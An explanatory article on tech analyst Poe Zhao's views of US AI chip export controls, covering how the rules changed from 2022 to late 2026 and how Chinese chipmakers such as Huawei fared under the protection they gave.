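# Poe Zhao on US chip export controls and China's shortage of AI computing power

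## Poe Zhao, his newsletter and the US chip rules

Poe Zhao is a technology analyst in Beijing who explains China's technology industry to readers abroad. He regularly writes about the US export controls on AI chips, which forbid American companies such as Nvidia to sell certain chips to China or require a licence for the sale. Zhao argues that the bans sheltered Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor, but that software and poor access to advanced factories still hold them back. He also argues that a shortage of compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models, pushes Chinese AI firms toward efficiency.

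AI Frontiers, which published an essay by Poe Zhao in February 2026, names him as the founder of Dailyio, a Chinese-language publication, and Hello China Tech, an English-language newsletter. Hello China Tech is written for investors, executives and strategists, and it covers chips with those readers in mind. When an Nvidia chip returned to the Chinese market in July 2025, the newsletter's podcast described the return as a stress test of Chinese chipmakers' business model and gave investors three metrics to watch.

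Zhao's views are unevenly documented. His newsletter posts are the main source, but some are behind a paywall. According to the newsletter directory Reletter, one of these is "DeepSeek: Blueprint, Not Breach", a post from October 2025 whose public subtitle gives the conclusion that Nvidia's moat "remains intact" but not the reasoning. Zhao's *Hello China Tech Podcast* fills part of the gap, since the show notes for its five episodes of July and August 2025 set out several arguments point by point. The podcast's named hosts are Alex Chen and Marcus Thompson, not Zhao, and its notes link to a statement on the use of generative AI in production. It conveys the newsletter's analysis, but its wording is weak evidence of how Zhao would put a point himself. The AI Frontiers essay, "China and the US Are Running Different AI Races", carries his own byline.

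His known writing on the controls runs from July 2025, when Washington was allowing a chip to be sold to China again, to February 2026. No views of his have been found from the time of the A100 and H800 bans, in 2022 and 2023, or on the November 2026 rule, the largest recent tightening.

### What the chips do and what the rules measure

An AI model is a very large table of numbers. Building it (training) and running it for users (inference) mostly involve multiplying those numbers together. Nvidia's data-centre chips do this faster than ordinary processors because they perform thousands of multiplications in parallel. Three properties of these chips have mattered to the regulators at one time or another.

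Processing speed, the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in a second, matters most in training. The speed of the links between chips matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for the others. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, matters most in inference, because a language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read through the model's numbers again.

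The regulators' main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Nvidia often quotes speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data and doubles the nominal speed. The H200's specifications list 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity, and its speed without it is about half that. All the speeds below exclude sparsity.

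| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under the limits of October 2023. It would take nearly seven H20s to match one H800 in raw arithmetic, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth. It can read through a model with 70 GB of weights about 57 times a second, compared with about 48 for the H800, and this limits how fast each chip can generate text for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, it reuses each reading, so arithmetic speed matters again. A chip that is poor for training can therefore be quite good for inference, and whether people saw the H20 as harmless or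 serious depended on which use they had in mind.

### From the first ban to the H200 opening

The controls have loosened as well as tightened, and the changes were considerable for Chinese buyers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

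The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues the controls, set the first general limits on AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a TPP, as BIS now calls the measure, of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s. The A100 was slightly above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the link, which it did with the H800. That chip's link speed was cut to 400 GB/s, but it kept the full arithmetic speed of the company's new flagship, the H100, so China could still buy a chip three times as fast as the A100 it had lost.

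BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. The bureau replaced link speed with "performance density", which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon, as a legal summary on Mondaq explains. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links, and that ended sales of the H800. For slower chips, the need for a licence depended on density, so that a buyer could not simply assemble the same power from many small, efficient ones. The lowest tier of the rule began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for somewhat slower chips. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Nvidia had again designed a chip to fall just under the limits, and it gave the H20 fast links and high memory bandwidth because the new rule limited neither.

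The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved much of that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system. This left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in 2026 that it did, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide* (2026) reports.

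In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, two properties that the 2023 thresholds had not covered. The government reversed the decision on 15 July. The first of Zhao's podcasts centres on these events.

A larger relaxation of the rules began in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. His announcement followed a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) put the decision into effect with a rule published on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, BIS judges applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Those limits are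 just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, and exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The permission came with conditions, set out in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A maker may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. Production for China must not take factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese customer must screen its own users to keep out prohibited parties. The US government also takes a 25% cut, according to Loveless (2026) in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Even so, US policy had changed sharply. In April 2025 the H20 was too powerful to sell without a licence, which Washington was withholding, but nine months later Washington was ready to license a chip nearly seven times as fast.

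Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason. Washington had not withdrawn its January policy allowing such sales, and Beijing was holding back its own approvals.

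### The rule of November 2026

These measures mainly governed where chips could go. The January 2026 rule required Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen out unauthorised remote users, but no measure stopped a Chinese company from remotely using a chip in another country. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. By November 2026, overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute, according to an estimate from the advisory firm Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

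BIS released the new rule, which targets this practice, on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) presents the measure as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment, but the rule works less directly than that suggests. It attaches a condition to the chips rather than declaring cloud computing an export: anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The requirement applies wherever abroad the data centre is located.

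"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200 chips, which is a small installation by the standards of companies that train leading models. The rule adds together data centres that share their workload over a network, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. Morrison Foerster read the control as also covering chips bought before a Chinese customer appeared and later used to serve one, even if their owner had no part in the original export. Computing power counts towards the threshold whatever the customer uses it for, except when it runs the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

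The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be sent on to forbidden destinations. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor can. The rule tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make on some designers' orders, but it also loosens controls by formally removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced.

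BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, cites a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Days earlier, Huang had resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department acted too late on Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. This fits the pattern of the previous two years, when the level of control changed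 with the state of the trade truce as well as with judgements about what a given chip can do.

Parts of the rule are unsettled. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers before November "contestable". There is also a gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*. Suppliers acted before these points were resolved. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia instructed the firms that build its AI servers to stop deliveries to the four countries in Southeast Asia, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order.

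## Zhao's argument that US bans sheltered Chinese chipmakers

When Washington bars an Nvidia chip from China, it also removes the main competitor of every Chinese AI chipmaker. Zhao calls profiting from this "geopolitical arbitrage", in which a US restriction hurts a Chinese company abroad but makes it money at home. In his podcast of 28 July 2025, he applied the idea to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist whose members need a licence to buy American technology. He argued that being on the list gives a chipmaker a competitive advantage in China. The episode also covered *xinchuang*, a government programme to replace foreign hardware and software in government, finance and state-owned companies.

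Chinese chipmakers benefit from both geopolitical arbitrage and subsidies, but the two work differently. The German broadcaster DW reports that Beijing has given companies hoping to rival Nvidia huge subsidies and tax breaks, which lower their costs at public expense. A US ban costs the Chinese treasury nothing and instead affects customers, because private companies that would gladly have bought Nvidia chips have to look elsewhere. Geopolitical arbitrage also differs from smuggling, which profits from gaps in the controls. Chinese chipmakers gain most when Washington enforces the controls strictly, because every Nvidia chip that slips into the country may take a sale from them.

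Calling the chipmakers' position "arbitrage" gives them a little too much credit. Zhao's other example in that episode is traders at the border with Kazakhstan who relabel brand-new cars as "used" on paper to sell them. Those traders create their own advantage, whereas the chipmakers did not help make the US rules and can only win customers and raise money while the rules keep Nvidia away.

The argument has four steps:

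1. A US ban takes the strongest competitor out of the Chinese market.
2. Chinese companies that need AI chips turn to Chinese makers they would otherwise have passed over.
3. The new sales, and the state's preference for domestic suppliers, let loss-making chipmakers raise money on the stock market.
4. The advantage lasts only while the competitor is away, so a chipmaker has to become competitive before it returns.

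Before 2025, the first two steps held only in part. The research group Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million AI chips to China in 2024, while Huawei, the telecoms company and China's leading AI chipmaker, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. The export limits of 2022 and 2023 had stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, but its weaker ones still outnumbered the 910B, the main Chinese alternative, by five to one. Chinese chipmakers got real shelter only in April 2025, when Washington blocked the H20 as well.

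### The stress test of July 2025

The H20 was off the market for three months. In the podcast of 21 July 2025, Zhao described this period as a "protected market" in which Chinese chipmakers could win over large buyers such as Tencent and ByteDance. He called Washington's reversal on 15 July "the ultimate stress test" because companies that had grown without a serious competitor would now face one.

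Chinese chipmakers offered a *pingti*, a Chinese term for an affordable alternative to a better-known product. A pingti only has to be cheaper than the original and good enough for the job. Zhao pointed out that switching is complicated by CUDA, the programming software that comes with Nvidia's chips and for which developers have written most AI code. A company that switches to a cheaper chip must adapt and retest its code, and paying engineers to do this can use up what it saved on hardware. He considered the two main obstacles to be this "ecosystem wall" and the "manufacturing wall", the chipmakers' poor access to advanced factories.

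Chinese industry opinion was, if anything, more critical of the substitutes. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, a newsletter's survey of responses that July, found that domestic makers had used the H20's absence to develop inference chips, some with larger memories and others with better support for popular models. Most people in the industry still considered the H20 the best option for inference in both performance and cost-effectiveness. If they were right, the substitutes did less work per yuan. The ban had also sheltered domestic makers less than "protected market" suggests, because some large companies had already bought many H20s. Estimates of the total supply in China ranged from 300,000 to a million.

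Zhao forecast a "dual-track market" in which Nvidia would serve customers who needed high performance and Chinese makers would concentrate on state contracts where security came first. He told investors to watch for a price war, for signs that Chinese makers could win paying business customers, and for progress in what he called the ecosystem race, the contest to get developers to adopt a chipmaker's software. He concluded that the era of easy growth was over and that survival now depended on "genuine competitiveness". A week later he advised investors to separate commercial revenue from orders directed by the state.

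### How Beijing kept Nvidia out

The open contest hardly took place, because the Chinese government stepped in to support its own chipmakers. In the summer of 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. By mid-August Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) were discussing, in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*, why China was publicly playing down its interest in a chip it had just regained access to. Remarks by American officials had not helped Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", a remark that *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026) quotes. Geopolitechs observed that such comments were spreading on Chinese social media and damaging Nvidia's image.

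In September the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025 and only about $50 million in the next, less than a thousandth of its revenue. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said large orders had never materialised because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Zhao's test was about competition, but the sales figures don't show how much of the shortfall was due to competition and how much to geopolitics.

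Beijing was selective about H200 purchases. In January 2026 it allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order some 400,000 of the chips, according to MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, while smaller companies with less acute needs were drawn towards domestic suppliers. In March, after months of talks, Beijing gave full approval for sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). By the autumn it was withholding approvals again, and Nvidia stopped shipping.

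These events weaken the fourth step of Zhao's argument, in which he expected the shelter to end when Washington relented. Washington relented twice, and each time Beijing protected Chinese chipmakers itself. Commercial demand for their chips also became harder to judge. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* mentions reported deals between Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, and both ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business. But it also says the government directs companies to "use domestic" and pays energy subsidies to data centres that do, so these private companies may be buying because of government policy rather than by their own choice.

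When Beijing made exceptions and let the largest companies choose, they chose Nvidia. Wendy Chang, a senior analyst at MERICS, called the H200 purchases "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions. The purchases are the closest thing to a test of how Chinese chips would do in open competition, and they support Zhao's doubts, although he was wrong to expect that Chinese chips would have to face such competition.

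On 16 September 2025, in "China's Analog Retaliation in the Chip War", Zhao (2025) wrote that Beijing was targeting mature chips as well as AI chips and that there were "no safe zones left". China had just opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips, to examine whether they were being sold below a fair price. These are simple components, made with older technology, that handle signals such as sound, temperature and voltage. In *China's semiconductor strategy*, Catarata (2025) wrote that the companies likely to be affected, including Texas Instruments, held 41% of the Chinese market, and saw the investigation as a sign of growing confidence in domestic makers.

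"How Beijing Rewired the Chip War in One Week" came out three days later. In it, Zhao described the CAC's bans, a public showing of chips from T-Head (Alibaba's chip unit), and Huawei's plans for high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that AI chips need) as a "coordinated AI independence push". "Coordinated" may be too strong, since Huawei presented its plans at a conference it holds every year.

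In July Zhao described the protection of Chinese chipmakers as a by-product of American policy that a US licence could end overnight. In his September posts he described it as Chinese policy, which Washington could not end. He did not retract his earlier view, but the change weakened his claim that easy growth was over, because the claim had rested on Nvidia's return, which Beijing was now preventing.

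### What became of the dual-track market

Zhao's forecast was right about the state's part of the market. In November 2025 Reuters reported a directive requiring all new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. This went further than Zhao's forecast that Chinese makers would win only the security-sensitive state contracts.

Nvidia's H200-generation sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. That would be $6,000 for each of the 400,000 chips that Beijing had cleared in January, a fraction of an H200's price, so those sales can account for only part of the orders. Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, with nothing from China. Companies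 often leave uncertain sales out of a forecast, so Nvidia may still expect to sell there again, but the forecast does mean that the high-performance track had no dependable supplier.

Figures for market share are rougher. Huang, who was lobbying to have the controls relaxed, said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market had fallen from 95% to zero. In December, the market research firm TrendForce projected in *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) that domestic chips would reach 50% of the market in 2026. Large H200 sales still looked likely at the time.

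Like Zhao, analysts who spoke to the *South China Morning Post* when Trump approved the H200 thought Chinese demand was large enough for American and domestic chips to grow together (Cao, *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*). The market did divide, but not in the way Zhao expected. In *Chinese companies are ramping up homegrown AI chips*, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research said in May 2026 that Chinese companies were moving towards "domestic-only" hardware for training but would still welcome the H200 for inference. If performance had decided the split, as Zhao forecast, companies would have used Nvidia chips for training, where raw speed matters most. Zhao's July forecast also did not account for Chinese companies meeting part of their need by renting chips abroad, including in Malaysia.

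### Sales and stock listings

Chinese chipmakers' revenue surged, but the timing does not always fit Zhao's argument. Cambricon's revenue grew roughly 44-fold in the first half of 2025, from a very small base. Bernstein Research analyst Stacy Rasgon told Fortune (2025) that a ban on the H20 was "effectively handing the AI market and training over" to Huawei, Cambricon and other local companies. But the ban began only in mid-April, and Huang said in July that an Nvidia system could take up to nine months from order to delivery. If Cambricon's production is similarly slow, it had started making most of the chips it sold in that half before the ban. Older US limits, and fear of new ones, are likelier causes of the growth.

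The listings pose the same problem, because preparations for them began before the H20 ban. MetaX, a Shanghai maker of AI chips, began formal preparation for its share sale in November 2024, and its competitor Moore Threads followed in January 2025, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025). Xie (2025), in *Survival, not scale*, argued that chipmakers were listing out of necessity rather than to grow, because private capital was drying up and US controls were restricting their access to advanced tools and factories. Analysts cited by Caixin Global (2025) attributed the listings to both the need for cash and the opening that restrictions on Nvidia had left.

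Zhao was cautious about the boom. In "Moore Threads' Record IPO: Blueprint or Gamble?", from 29 September 2025, he saw the regulator's 88-day approval of the listing as a signal of Beijing's technological ambitions, and added that "the real battle is just beginning". Investors were less cautious. Moore Threads rose about 500% on its first day of trading and MetaX nearly 700%, while Biren, another chipmaker, gained 76% in Hong Kong after raising more than $700 million, according to Particle.news' *China's AI IPO Boom Tests Public Markets*. Moore Threads' shares were then worth about six times what the company had just sold them for, but most of that gain went to the people who had been allotted shares, and the company could not spend it on research.

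Other companies followed, including Tencent-backed Enflame, which filed in January 2026 to list in Shanghai. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, described such start-ups as "national champions" in the making. New listings in the wider boom had raised $54 billion by the end of August, according to Fortune's *China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (2026).

Moore Threads' results for the first half of 2026 are early evidence on Zhao's question about what comes after the listing. Revenue rose 147%, to 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million), and the net loss shrank by 96%, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). The company is still small. Nvidia earned more than nine times that revenue from H200-generation chips in China in a single quarter, even with Beijing rationing them. Moore Threads'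 gross profit grew more slowly than its revenue, which implies that its gross margin fell from about 69% to 57%. The cause could be a price war of the kind Zhao told investors to watch for, more expensive components, or a shift to less profitable products.

### Huang's warning and the reply to it

Jensen Huang also believes that US restrictions shelter Chinese chipmakers, but he thinks this protection makes them strong, whereas Zhao thought in July 2025 that it had left them untested and exposed. *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026) reports his remarks that limits on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market, where it could gain scale and develop competing technologies and standards. Huawei could then extend Chinese influence abroad, much as he believes happened with 5G telephone networks. Huang has an obvious commercial interest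 in making this argument, though he accepted that national security must rule out some sales.

Others argue that American sales would make little difference. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that the Chinese government was "dead set" on building its own chip ecosystem and had been trying for over a decade. The research firm Rhodium Group accepts much of Huang's argument, saying that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But it doubts that selling H20s could reverse the effect, because Beijing wants to end its dependence on the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis with a different objection, which is that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, so the controls should stay. Protection from competition also helps Chinese chipmakers less if they cannot meet demand,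 and MERICS put the projected output of Chinese AI chips at a fraction of domestic demand.

Events since July 2025 favour the sceptics on one point. Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, and Beijing turned most of them away, which casts doubt on the idea that access to American chips would by itself slow the Chinese programme. This does not show that the controls never mattered. Beijing's refusals came after nearly three years of controls, and that experience shaped the debate in China. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of that debate by the American research group Emerging Technology Observatory, found that opponents of buying the H200 feared falling back into dependence. Their clearest evidence was the H20, which Washington had blocked even though it met the US limits.

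## Whether Huawei's Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's

Protection from competition with Nvidia helps a Chinese chipmaker only if customers can run their models on its chips and factories can make enough of those chips. Zhao's ecosystem wall concerns the first condition, and his manufacturing wall concerns the second. Huawei is the best test of both because it is China's leading AI chipmaker.

### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

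Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs it on a particular kind of chip. Nvidia's CUDA software comes with many well-tuned kernels, and it works only on Nvidia's chips, as ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* points out. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018.

Moving a standard model to Ascend can be fairly easy, since Huawei's software can translate PyTorch models, according to Tom's Hardware. The custom code that a leading lab has written for itself is harder to move. Engineers have to rewrite each custom kernel to suit Ascend's memory and arithmetic units, and they may also have to change the number format. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for cheap and capable open models, trains in an 8-bit format called FP8, which Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C,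 cannot process directly. According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026), DeepSeek has therefore converted its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip. Engineers then have to adapt the code that passes data between chips, check that the model's answers have not changed, and find whatever is slowing it down.

Older Ascend chips also required a different style of programming. On an Nvidia chip, a programmer writes instructions for one thread of work and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. The older Ascends applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers, which uses silicon efficiently but is hard to program. Sun (2025) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2025 that the company did not support CUDA because it might one day become unavailable. Huawei has still moved closer to CUDA. Its Ascend 950,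 in mass production since early 2026, can run Nvidia-style threads, and Wccftech says the new version of CANN offers near drop-in replacements for CUDA components. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code, so outside developers can fix faults themselves.

TileLang is meant to reduce the work of rewriting kernels. Most kernels cut large tables of numbers into blocks, or tiles, and move each tile into the chip's small, fast memory to work on it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues explain in *TileLang* that these patterns are clear, but making them run fast takes careful tuning for each chip. Programmers describe the steps in TileLang's Python-like code, and a compiler turns them into instructions for the hardware. A lab can then reuse much of its code on another make of chip, but only if someone has built a good compiler for that chip. TileLang also doesn't replace the rest of CUDA's libraries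 and tools.

According to AIgazine's summary of his analysis, Zhao saw FP8 and TileLang as calculated steps towards an AI ecosystem under Chinese control. "Control" is too strong a word for TileLang, since it is open source and AMD, an American chipmaker, promotes it for its own chips.

### DeepSeek V4 as a test of the ecosystem wall

Zhao published "DeepSeek: Blueprint, Not Breach" on 1 October 2025. Two days earlier, DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp, a model that supported CANN at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. Zhao acknowledged that China's AI industry was rallying around a new programming language but still judged Nvidia's moat intact.

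DeepSeek's experience that year supported him. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. It has never confirmed this account, and Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, which relies on a *Financial Times* report, suggests that DeepSeek may simply have had too little time to move its programs to CANN.

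DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, was a harder test of his judgement. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network on each piece of text. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. DeepSeek wrote some of the kernels in TileLang instead of Nvidia's CUDA. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips could run V4 on the day of its release, as could those of Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads.

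AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter analysis of DeepSeek's V4 release, says the company delayed the model by almost three months to make inference run properly on Huawei's chips, and that most other Chinese labs could not have waited that long. But other labs can now study and reuse what DeepSeek learned.

By December 2026 DeepSeek was using Ascend 950 chips to serve a later model, V4.1-Flash, to large numbers of users. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software that does this. According to DeepSeek's own figures, each Ascend chip brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. If the chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, seven weeks of continuous use would cover its purchase price, before electricity and other costs. DeepInfer also runs on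 Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek has not committed itself to Huawei.

### Training on Ascend

Replacing Nvidia's chips is harder for training than for inference. In training, one broken machine can hold up all the others, whereas a company serving users can run many separate copies of a model, so a broken machine affects only one copy. Cunningham estimates that one GB300, a leading Nvidia chip, does the inference work of three to five Ascends but the training work of eight to ten. By his figures, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the final training run of a model like Kimi K3, one of China's best, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in about five.

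It is not certain which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei says its chips did part of the training for the smaller version, V4-Flash, and DeepSeek has not disclosed the rest. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek still trained the model on Nvidia chips.

The best evidence for large-scale training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, another model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so its training needed about 10²⁵ operations. He estimates that 50,000 older Chinese chips could do this in about 33 days.

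Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. China can therefore complete a very large training run without Nvidia, but LongCat performs well below the leading models, and nobody has yet shown that China can train a leading model that way. DeepSeek reportedly plans to try in 2027, using the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for V5 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

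These results make inference the natural first use for Chinese chips, the reverse of the split Neil Shah of Counterpoint described in May 2026. Chinese officials seem to agree. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told labs to use domestic chips for inference while considering H200s for advanced research.

### Why SMIC is stuck near 7 nanometres

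Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon. The United States and its allies do not let China buy the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker and Huawei's main supplier, has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes. Each extra pass slows production and adds cost and risk.

SMIC's best process in mass production belongs to the "7-nanometre" generation, an industry label rather than a measurement. The process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the one Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the 5-nanometre generation before 2030.

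Huawei could make up for this with larger chips, but a larger piece of silicon, or die, is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same calculation gives about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size for this reason. The smaller size reduces performance, and the 950 has a lower total processing performance than its predecessor, the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took this decline as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips in large numbers.

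### Why memory limits output

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about SMIC in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They forecast that SMIC would soon make enough dies for several million Ascend chips a year, but that Huawei would not have enough high-bandwidth memory for that many.

On 2 December 2024, Washington announced limits on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks of HBM to China between those dates. Huawei used this stockpile in 2025 while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, prepared to produce its own HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs without the memory shortage.

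Huawei found a partial way round the HBM shortage. An AI model mainly needs arithmetic to read a prompt and memory bandwidth to write an answer. Huawei designed the 950PR, one version of its new chip, for reading prompts. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. That would leave the HBM for the 950DT, the version better suited to writing answers.

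| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's AI chips | Computing power compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, domestic HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | not given |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | about 4% |
| Epoch AI, median | 1.5 million | under 4% |

The forecasts differ less than they seem to. Epoch AI also finds that domestic HBM is enough for only about 240,000 chips. Its total of 1.5 million also includes 750,000 chips with the slower memory, 430,000 that use stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 that use newly smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models at scale, a judgment that now looks too pessimistic.

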